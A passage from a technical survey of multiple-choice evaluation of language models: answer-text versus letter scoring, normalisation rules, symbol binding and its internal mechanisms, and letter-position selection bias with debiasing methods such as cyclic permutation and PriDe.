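In the bath example, the four options together have less than 1% of the probability. The rest is spread over everything else the model could write, including "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which would be good answers but are not on the list. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argue in *Surface Form Competition* that this distorts answer-text scoring. All possible texts share a total probability of one, so any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". An option can therefore lose because there are more common ways to say the same thing. When asked for the most populous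 nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Holtzman and colleagues recommend the ratio, with one refinement. They found that estimates of an answer's probability with no context at all vary wildly, so they measure it after a short phrase typical of the test, such as "because" for a question about causes. On each GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tried, this rule was best or tied for best on most datasets. These are the largest GPT-3's scores on three four-option tests, without solved examples:

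| Test | No question | Raw | Per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Each rule scores highest on one dataset, and the column for answers scored without the question helps explain why. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most likely without the question is right only 10.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it makes sense to divide out that likelihood. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, that option is right more often than chance, so dividing out its likelihood discards useful information. Holtzman and colleagues note that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are strange in themselves, and that right answers on ARC-Easy are often stock phrases.

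To test whether competition between wordings was to blame, one experiment reversed the questions in COPA, a test of causes and effects. The original version compares "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options now lead to the same text, so different wordings no longer compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer about 55 times less probable in the original version but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

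The accuracy figures support the theory less well. Averaged over eight models, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of raw scoring by only 0.7 points, while using the ratio on the original questions raised it by 2.9. The largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6% when the questions were reversed. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Still, the ratio may help for reasons other than competition between synonyms.

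Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much damage synonyms can do. They add up the probability of the listed answers, much as one adds up the letter mass. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is all that synonyms can have. Even if every bit of it belonged to words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general:

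```
synonyms cannot change the choice if
1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)
```

An evaluator can raise the total probability on the permitted replies by listing the options in the prompt and adding a solved example. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models with questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They compared a prompt with the question alone, one that also listed the answers in a sentence, and one with lettered options. With letters and one solved example, nearly all the probability fell on the permitted replies in every model.

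A higher total probability on the listed answers didn't always come with higher accuracy. Two base models, GPT-3 Curie and Meta's OPT 30B, did best when shown only the question, which gave the listed answers the least total probability. Across prompts on MMLU, the rank correlation between this total and accuracy was −0.84 for both models, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 for the instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from about 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 points, but accuracy by 12. Listing the options makes a model more likely to repeat one of them, which it can do without knowing which is right.

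The ratio always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually lowered the strongest models' scores when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend giving base models the question alone and normalising, and giving instruction-tuned models lettered options without normalising. The ratio also has its own competition problem, because it lowers the score of an answer that fits many questions and is therefore probable even without one.

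Even with better rules for combining token probabilities, an answer's score still depends on its wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes this dependence as a basic weakness of the method, since two phrasings with the same meaning can get different scores, and the one with rarer words tends to score lower.

### Letters against answer texts on 20 datasets

Letters avoid competition between synonyms, because the prompt gives each option one short name. They help only if the model can connect that name with the option's content. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared the methods on GPT-3 and two OpenAI models built from it: InstructGPT, which had further training to follow instructions, and Codex, which had further training on Python code. With five solved examples, they scored as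 follows on OpenBookQA:

| Model | Raw | Per token | Ratio | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0% | 46.8% | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 41.8% | 49.6% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 43.0% | 51.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 scored 16 points lower with letters than with the best answer-text rule, while Codex scored 17 points higher. Codex's extra training on code raised the best answer-text score by 8 points and the letter score by almost 42. Python files contain little school science, so most of the gain in the letter score probably came from the model getting better at using the letters. The same reversal appeared on a story-completion test and a reading-comprehension test.

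Robinson and colleagues then ran Codex on 20 datasets, with as many solved examples as fitted in the prompt. Letters were ahead on all but 4, by 9.7 points on average. The comparison favoured answer texts by using, for each dataset, whichever of the three scoring rules did best on the test questions. But it also favoured letters, because the team had picked Codex from the models that handled them well. Computing limits left some results missing, including the answer-text score for HellaSwag, a test on which answer texts are far ahead in later work.

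The four exceptions were AG News, PIQA, RiddleSense and Winogrande. Robinson and colleagues point out that AG News, RiddleSense and Winogrande tend to have very short answers, often a single word, so length and phrasing distort the scores less. PIQA asks how to do everyday physical tasks, and some of its questions read like unfinished sentences.

### Four arguments for letters

Robinson and colleagues argue mainly that answer-text scoring mixes up how good an answer is with how ordinary its wording is. If a question asks which line comes from *Macbeth*, the right one may be the least probable because of its old-fashioned English. To test this, they randomly changed the capitals or inserted stray spaces in the answer options given to Codex. Changing capitals lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points with answer-text scoring and 1.3 with letter scoring. Inserting spaces lowered it by 10.3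 and 0.5 points. The largest gap among the 20 datasets was on Cosmos QA, whose text has irregular spacing. Letter scoring reached 82.4% there, and answer-text scoring 38.1%.

Recent models show the same pattern once they are large enough. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) gave 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families pairs of sentences that differed only in the stressed word. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a right answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The smaller models were more accurate when Pasternak compared the sentences' probabilities than when the prompt labelled the sentences A and B and asked for the better one. Some larger models did better with letters, and the largest Gemma 4 reached 95.3%. Pasternak then marked the stressed word with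 random symbols instead of capitals, bold or italics. Accuracy fell with both methods, but it fell less with letters, and the number of cases in which letters were significantly more accurate rose from five to twelve. The argument for scoring letters therefore holds for models that can do the letter task and for answers with unusual wording. It is weaker where natural wording is part of what the test measures, as on HellaSwag.

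Robinson and colleagues also argue that letter scores need no normalisation. Scoring letters does spare the evaluator from choosing how to normalise, a choice that changed GPT-3's OpenBookQA score by 25 points. The evaluator must still make other choices, such as which spellings of a letter to count, and a model may favour certain letters regardless of the answers they label.

Answer-text scoring doesn't let the model compare the options, which is their third point. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others, and neither does a question that begins "Which of the following". How much this matters depends on the test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples:

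| Test | Letters | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Scoring letters works better on exam questions, while scoring answer texts works better when the task is to continue or complete a passage. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because continuing a passage is close to what models do in pretraining, and choosing a letter for its ending is not. Solved examples narrowed the gaps, but the less suitable method often still scored lower even with ten of them. The letters' lead on science questions is probably somewhat overstated, because the team normalised answer-text scores only by token count. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 had scored 14 points higher with the ratio than with token normalisation.

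A model can also compare options that have no letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes a hybrid method that lists the options without labels in the prompt and then scores their full texts. The need to compare options is therefore a reason to show them in the prompt, but only indirectly a reason to score letters.

The last argument for letter scoring is that it takes less computation. With four options, answer-text scoring takes four passes through the model, or eight with the ratio, while letter scoring takes one. Robinson and colleagues needed 4.3 times fewer calls with letters. Much of the extra computation can be avoided, though, because all the options follow the same question. Ding stored the model's computation for the question and reused it for each option. On 541 questions, this and a change in memory handling made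 the program about 2.2 times as fast without changing any output. Letter scoring still takes less computation, but when the evaluator runs the model locally, the difference can be much smaller than the difference in the number of passes.

### OLMES and current practice

By 2024, developers were reporting scores from both methods under the same benchmark name. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used answer texts, and 78.6% in Meta's model card, which used letters. Both used 25 solved examples. Llama 3 8B was almost level with the older Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard, where the older model scored 59.4%, but 11 points ahead of it when scored by letters.

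*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard meant to end such confusion. It fixes the prompt and five solved examples for each of ten tests. Evaluators score each base model on both option letters and answer texts, then report the higher score. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, that is 79.3%, from scoring the letters.

Running both methods is useful because their scores change differently as models improve. On ARC-Challenge, the 8 weakest of 15 models scored near chance with letters but above chance with answer texts, so only answer-text scoring could distinguish them. Answer-text scoring limited the scores of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% with answer texts and 93.7% with letters. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through training. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose past the answer-text score, which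 levelled off. An evaluator using only letters would have missed the earlier progress. This fits the finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that skill with lettered options can develop separately from knowledge.

OLMES also fixes the normalisation for each test. It uses the ratio for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unexpected words. For ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa, it divides by character count. It applies no correction to BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", or to WinoGrande, where the scored text is the same for every option. Across the 15 models, these fixed choices score at most 1.1 points lower on average than picking the best rule for each model afterwards. That weakens the complaint about normalisation for well-studied tests, but no such results exist for a new test.

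Reporting the higher of two scores can mean that two models in the same column were scored by different methods, and it favours whichever result happened to come out high. The OLMES results therefore mark every score that comes from letters.

The choice of method can also affect which training text a developer chooses. A developer might compare small models that differ only in their training text to decide which text to use for a larger model. Qian and colleagues used existing models of this kind to compare evaluation setups. Two reasonable setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The training text that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other. One setup scored answer texts and the other scored letters, but they also differed in normalisation and in how they combined scores. Qian and colleagues recommend scoring answer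 texts for small models and find that scoring letters becomes more competitive as models get larger.

Current papers use a mixture of methods. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the normalisation that OLMES specifies for each test. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, scores each answer text for base models and divides the score by the text's length in bytes, but has instruction-tuned models write out a reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, ranks the options by log-probability for open models and uses written answers for closed models, whose probabilities are not available.

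HELM made a similar change for all models. Mai and Liang explain that it stopped using token probabilities for MMLU because many companies' interfaces, including Claude 3's, do not return them. HELM now uses the letter the model writes as its answer. Claude 3 at first replied in full sentences despite the solved examples, so they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt.

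## How a model connects an answer with its letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to identify the right option and then produce the letter printed beside it. The second step is easy for people, but some models fail at it. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, GPT-3 had to choose between pizza, a lollipop and French beans. With the options in that order, its most probable token was A, for pizza. When the team reversed the order, it was still A, which now meant French beans.

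The ability that GPT-3 lacked here is called symbol binding. Robinson and colleagues measure it by asking the same question with its options in every possible order. A question with n options has n! orders (6 for three options, 24 for four). For each order, the evaluator records the content of the option the model chose, such as "pizza". The proportion of plurality agreement is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequently chosen option.

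A model that always answers A scores 1/n. Each food in the pizza question comes first in two of the six orders, so such a model chooses each food twice and scores 2/6. In general:

```
always the same letter:   (n − 1)! / n! = 1/n
always the same content:  n! / n! = 1
```

With n options, no model can score below 1/n, because the option it chooses most often gets at least an equal share of the choices. A model that chose at random each time would score slightly higher, about 35% with four options, because one option would come out ahead by chance. The score doesn't depend on whether the most-chosen option is correct, so a model that always chose the lollipop would score 100%. A high score is therefore good evidence of symbol binding, even if the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. But a low score is harder to interpret, because a model that can bind letters to options may still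 switch options when the order changes if it lacks that knowledge.

Robinson and colleagues tested seven models on 100 questions from OpenBookQA. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model were by far the most consistent. GPT-3 scored about half as high, and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model of similar size, scored lower still. GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, and a smaller InstructGPT model all scored close to 25%. Solved examples in the prompt raised the scores. The most consistent models were also the ones that had gained accuracy from letter scoring.

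The further training that turned GPT-3 into Codex and the largest InstructGPT model must therefore have improved its symbol binding. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps because programs often refer to an item by its name or its place in a list. Model size seems to matter too, since training on code helped GPT-2 very little.

### The "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla

The largest version of DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for the parts of it that produce the answer letter. They first compared three sizes of the model on MMLU, with five solved examples:

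| Parameters | Letters | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model had learned some answers but could not match them to their letters. To check this, the team wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to "concent" when one option is "concent". Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones put their probability on the four letters but divided it evenly, so their letter distribution was useless despite the high letter mass.

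As a model processes a prompt, it builds up a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Each of its layers adds something to these lists, and the final list at the last position is the h from which the model computes its logits. An attention head is a small unit within a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the later token it computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each earlier token it computes a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies:

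```
weight of token j = exp(query · key_j) / (sum of exp(query · key) over all tokens so far)
output of the head = sum of weight_j × value_j
```

A head "attends" to the tokens it gives large weights. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in all. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately.

The logit of A is u_A · h, and h is the sum of everything the heads and blocks have added, apart from a common scaling factor. The logit is therefore also a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each unit directly adds to it. Lieberum and colleagues did this on six MMLU subjects that Chinchilla handles well. They found that 45 units (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave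 the first question's letter.

Some of these 32 heads attend to all the letters about equally, and others mostly to one fixed letter. The most informative are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the right option. In the astronomy example, such a head would attend to the B in front of "Mercury" and raise the logit of B.

The hidden state at that B cannot show that Mercury is right, because the model has not yet reached that word. The heads must get this information elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues propose the following sequence, parts of which they confirmed by experiment:

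1. Other heads, which they call content gatherers, carry information from the end of the right option's text to the last position.
2. A correct letter head uses this information to form a query that roughly means "second item in the list".
3. The keys at the four letters encode each letter's place in the list, so the query matches the key at B.
4. The head copies the value at B, which encodes the letter itself, and this raises B's logit.

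The team could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. The compressed versions also worked when the team replaced the line breaks between options with full stops or removed the introductory sentence.

With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the original effect. The keys therefore seem to encode partly a label's place in the list and partly the particular letters A to D. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even when the team left the model unchanged, and in the cases they examined, the heads put almost no attention on the numbers.

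Other results were puzzling. The two units with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the team replaced their outputs and let the change affect the rest of the model. When B was the right answer, this kind of replacement moved B's logit in the wrong direction for almost every unit, and Lieberum and colleagues say they don't know why. They also did not study how the model determines which option's content is correct. Because Chinchilla's weights are not public, outsiders could not check the results on the same model.

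### The colour task and the layers that set the letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied models with public weights. They designed a colour task that tests symbol binding alone, with questions like this invented one:

```
Phrase: Grass is green. What color is grass?
Choices:
A. brown
B. green
C. white
D. red
The correct answer is:
```

The prompt contains the answer, and every model the team tested could write the colour correctly when there were no options, so any errors must come from the multiple-choice format. The team placed the right answer in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels (A to D, the letters Q, Z, R and X, and the numbers 1 to 4), which made 12 versions of each question. Many models scored at or near 100% on the colour questions but far lower on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those harder tests come mainly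 from the difficulty of the questions.

To see how a model learns this skill, the team tested saved copies of Olmo 7B, a base model, from different points in training. Its accuracy on the colour test rose from about chance to almost 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of roughly 652,000, but it still did badly on the harder tests then. The rise on the colour test resembles the sudden one that Gu and colleagues saw in a related OLMo model's letter score on MMLU.

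Before the jump, the model's logits did not separate the letters. Just after it, the right letter usually ranked first, but by a small margin that kept growing with further training. A model early in training can therefore have high accuracy and a nearly flat distribution over the letters. Even the fully trained model had small margins on tests that were difficult for it, including on questions it answered correctly. Small margins make it easier for a preference between letters to change the answer.

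To find where the letter is settled, Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a question with the right answer at A, and check that the model answers A.
2. Run the same question with the right answer at B, check that the model answers B, and save its hidden states.
3. Run the first version again, but after one chosen layer replace the hidden state at the last position with the saved one.
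4. See whether the answer changes from A to B, and repeat the test for every layer.

In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, replacing the state before layer 22 changed nothing. Replacing it at layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head in that layer caused most of the change. The same layer mattered for the colour questions and for HellaSwag, so the model seems to use the same mechanism for easy and hard questions. The team also applied the final logit calculation to the hidden states of earlier layers. The right letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29, shortly after the layer where the answer switched.

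When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, none of which were options, and switched to the correct label only at layer 29. A small Qwen 2.5 model also gave probability to A, B, C and D first. When Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct answer in the same position but changed the labels from letters to numbers, the decisive layer in Olmo was again 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position.

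### Choosing the content before the letter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) checked more directly whether models find the answer's position first and then look up its label. Their experiment is part of *MIB*, a set of tests for methods of studying models' internals. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, labelled D, in one prompt and the second option, labelled R, in another. The experimenter copies part of the hidden state from the second prompt into the first. The model should then answer B, the second label in the first prompt, if that part encodes the position, and R if it encodes the label.

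The team found both kinds of information, at different places in the models. On the colour task, copying the position at each model's best layer produced the predicted answer in 91% to 100% of cases across three models. On ARC's easier science questions, copying the position did so in 84% and 88% of cases in two models. These tests used only questions the models answered correctly, so the results show how binding works when it succeeds.

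In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) asked where in the prompt each step happens. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 ARC questions and a version of the colour task that says "This object is white" instead of naming an object. Their prompts end with "Answer: (", so the model's next token is the letter.

The team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input. One probe predicted the winning option from the states after the last option. At the line break that ends the option list, it was already accurate in the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", it became accurate only in later layers.

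A probe trained on ordinary questions cannot distinguish "second option" from "letter B", because the two always coincide. Wong and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters and leaving the texts in place. If the astronomy options were labelled C, A, D and B, Mercury would still be second, but its letter would be A. They then applied the same probes without retraining. At the line break, the probe still identified the winner's position but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, it identified the new letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option by its content once they have processed the whole list, and convert the choice into a letter just before they answer.

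Patching supports the second step more strongly than the first. Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the hidden state that the winner probe uses with the same part from another run. At the final bracket, this moved the letter's logit to its value in the other run, and sometimes beyond it. At the line break after the options, it had almost no effect, even though the probe could identify the winner there. The information the probe finds there may not influence the answer, or the model may store the same choice in several places, so that changing one is not enough.

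Another experiment does suggest that models use what they store about individual options. At the line break after each option, a probe could predict whether the model would choose that option. Wong and colleagues swapped the letters of two options, then copied the signal the probe had detected to the option that now had the original letter. On a scale where 1 means the original letter's logit fully returned, the recovery was 0.87 for Llama and 0.45 for Qwen3. When they copied the signal to the option with the original content instead, the recovery was close to zero. They conclude that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the option with the original content already had the signal, so copying it there changed nothing.

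Copying the whole hidden state after an option, instead of just this signal, also carried its letter across. When the content stayed in place and the letters were swapped, the recovery was 1.02 for Llama and 0.76 for Qwen3. The model must therefore have combined the option with its letter by the time it reached the line break. Feng and Steinhardt found something similar in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model, two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", followed by a film review. Copying the hidden states of just the last part of each word and the space after it was enough to swap the letters in the model's answers.

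This differs from Chinchilla, whose correct letter heads attend to the letters themselves. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also describes heads that attend to the options' content, in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These heads copy whichever option they attend to. When a misleading passage made Llama 3 choose a wrong option, restoring only the main head's original attention raised the right option's probability by 42 percentage points on average. Models may therefore find the letter in different ways, so a finding about one model's heads need not apply to another's.

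### Missing knowledge or failed binding

Accuracy alone cannot show whether wrong letters come from missing knowledge or from failed binding. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions, finds the letter for a known answer in a share b of cases, and otherwise guesses:

```
accuracy = k·b + (1 − k·b) / 4
```

An accuracy of 40% gives k·b = 0.2. The model could identify the correct answer to a fifth of the questions and always bind it to its letter, or identify every correct answer and bind it to its letter only a fifth of the time.

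A copying test such as the colour task solves this by putting the answer in the prompt, which makes k equal to 1. If the same model scored 55% on the colours, b would be 0.4, and k on the original test would be 0.5. This assumes that binding is as reliable on hard questions as on easy ones, but the small margins on Olmo's harder tests give some reason to doubt that. The copying test should also use the same labels as the real test, because Chinchilla could handle A to D but not 1 to 4.

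Another check is to score the text of each answer, which requires no letters. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version scored six points higher this way than with letters. The gap is probably due to a weak connection between answers and their letters, since the model also failed the copying test, though other differences between the two methods could also explain it.

An evaluator can test individual questions by reordering the options. If a model chooses the same wrong content in all 24 orders of four options, it can bind letters to content but has the answer wrong. If it chooses the same letter in all 24, that letter is not evidence of the model's knowledge. If the choice changes without a clear pattern, the evaluator also needs one of the other tests.

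With access to the hidden states, researchers can also look for knowledge that the model's answer does not reflect. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained probes to predict the right option and compared them with the models' own answers. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the probes were only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gaps were 19.6 and 21.3 points. The first result suggests that binding errors lower these models' MMLU scores only slightly. The second is not clear evidence of failed binding, because the same models could connect answers with letters on the other tests. Park and colleagues suspect that the models tend to give a definite answer even when they should decline. A probe trained on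 labelled answers may also learn patterns in the test that the model doesn't use.

Binding can also fail because a model never forms the connection, or because it forms the connection but doesn't use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied this without lettered options, using prompts that paired eight nouns with eight action words and then asked for the word that went with one of the nouns. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still found the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. In a similar task with six pairs, pushing the hidden state towards the probe's choice raised accuracy by an average of 17 points across eight models. This suggests that in at least some of the wrong answers, the model had formed the right connection but failed to use it.

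## Moving the correct answer to another letter

The letter bias that Xue and colleagues found in finetuned models also appears in models without such finetuning. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models the MMLU test with every correct answer moved to A, then B, then C, then D, using prompts without solved examples. They used letter scoring for open models and took the first token GPT-3.5 wrote as its answer.

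| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

GPT-3.5 led LLaMA-30B by 14 points with the options in their original order, but LLaMA-30B led by 3 points when every correct answer was moved to A. On a sample of 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 chose C most often (32.3%) and D least often (19.6%).

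The full study covered 20 models and two more tests, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The four sizes of LLaMA were trained on the same text but had no common pattern of preferences, which suggests that the bias doesn't come simply from some letters being correct more often in the training text. Zheng and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, including model size and the order of the training data. Each model's preferences were moderately similar from one subject to another. Solved examples in the prompt could weaken the bias, but they could also change which letters a model favored. LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five.

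### Measuring selection bias

Counting how often a model chooses each letter is a fair measure only if each letter is right equally often. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the recall of each letter, which is the model's accuracy on the questions where that letter is right. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls:

```
RStd = sqrt( average over letters of (recall of letter − mean recall)² )
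```

A model with no preference has roughly equal recalls and an RStd near 0. A model that answered A to every four-option question would have recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and an RStd of 43. On MMLU, RStd was 5.5 for GPT-3.5, 8.5 for LLaMA-30B and 24.2 for Falcon-7B, whose accuracy was no better than guessing.

When each question appears in only one order, the recall for each letter comes from a different set of questions, so RStd can also reflect how hard those questions are. For example, in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rate each option separately, so the order of the options could not affect its ratings. Its recall for D was 77.4%, and rose to 82.6% when they left out questions whose right answer was an option such as "all of the above". Such options are hard to judge alone, and 37 of the 41 were at D. For methods that show the options together, they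 avoid this problem by asking every question in four orders, so that all four recalls come from the same questions.

### Preference for a letter or for a position

In the usual layout, B is the second option. A model that favours B may favour the letter itself, which Zheng and colleagues call token bias, or the second place in the list, which they call position bias. They used two tests to separate these biases.

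One test shuffled the letters, so the labels down the page might read B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, and a preference for the first position no longer favours any one letter. If position were the main cause, RStd should fall substantially, but for GPT-3.5 on MMLU it only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. The other test removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and RStd fell to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the letters themselves are the main cause.

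Position still mattered in some models. Removing the letters lowered RStd only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA-30B and from 6.7 to 6.1 for Falcon-40B. For Llama 2 13B, RStd rose from 7.5 to 9.6, possibly because the model's letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other. With open models, removing the letters also meant comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, so the different scoring method may explain some of the change in RStd.

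Later studies disagree about how much of the bias comes from the letter and how much from its position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated a shuffling test from the 2023 study and found that RStd changed too differently from model to model to rule out position. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, the models still favoured some symbols, and shuffling them changed the bias unpredictably. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could answer legal questions from the options alone and found that position mattered more than the letter. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) used nonsense questions and found that some models relied on the label, some on the position, some on which answers had been right in the solved examples, and some on a combination. The balance therefore seems to depend on the model and the test.

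Changing the prompt did little to lower GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU. The RStd ranged from 3.8 to 8.1 with lowercase letters, numbers or bracketed letters as labels. Telling the model that the options were in random order gave 6.1, and having it reason step by step gave 4.5.

### Averaging over orders

An evaluator can reduce both preferences at once by asking each question in several orders. The probability of a letter in each order counts towards the option beside it:

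```
score of an option = average over orders of P(letter beside that option)
```

With four options, using every order takes 24 runs of the model, while cyclic permutation takes four. The options, numbered by their original places, appear as 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Each option appears with each letter once, so all the options benefit equally if the model favours one letter.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, the model answered A in all four cyclic orders of the options, so it chose the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, only once. But when its probabilities for each option were averaged over the four orders, the correct answer had 0.38 and the runner-up had 0.24. The probabilities therefore contained some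 information about the correct answer that could not be seen from the chosen letter alone. Khan and colleagues selected the question by a rule that required averaging to succeed, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

Across the 20 models Zheng and colleagues tested, cyclic permutation lowered RStd on MMLU by an average of 8.7 and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. It changed about a quarter of LLaMA-30B's answers, 41% of them from wrong to right and 24% from right to wrong. Zheng and colleagues compare the method to combining several experts, which may help explain why accuracy rises as the bias falls.

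If an interface doesn't return probabilities, an evaluator can take a majority vote over the written answers, as Hanna and Feng did. Someone who needs only an overall accuracy may not have to reorder anything, though individual answers can still depend on the order. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved each right answer to all four letters and found that some models tended to avoid D. The average of the four runs was still very close to the result in the original order, because each letter was right about equally often in the original test.

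Reordering also can't remove clues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that, even after averaging over the four positions, models could still pick out right answers without seeing the question.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues devised a cheaper remedy called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It treats each observed probability as the product of a preference for the letter, called the prior, and a belief about the content beside it:

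```
P(letter) = prior(letter) × belief(option beside the letter) / Z
```

Z is the sum of these products over all the letters, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the astronomy question has only two options. The model's beliefs are 0.6 for Mercury and 0.4 for Venus, and its prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

| Order | Product for A | Product for B | P(A) | P(B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
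| A. Mercury, B. Venus | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Mercury |
| A. Venus, B. Mercury | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.39 | Venus |

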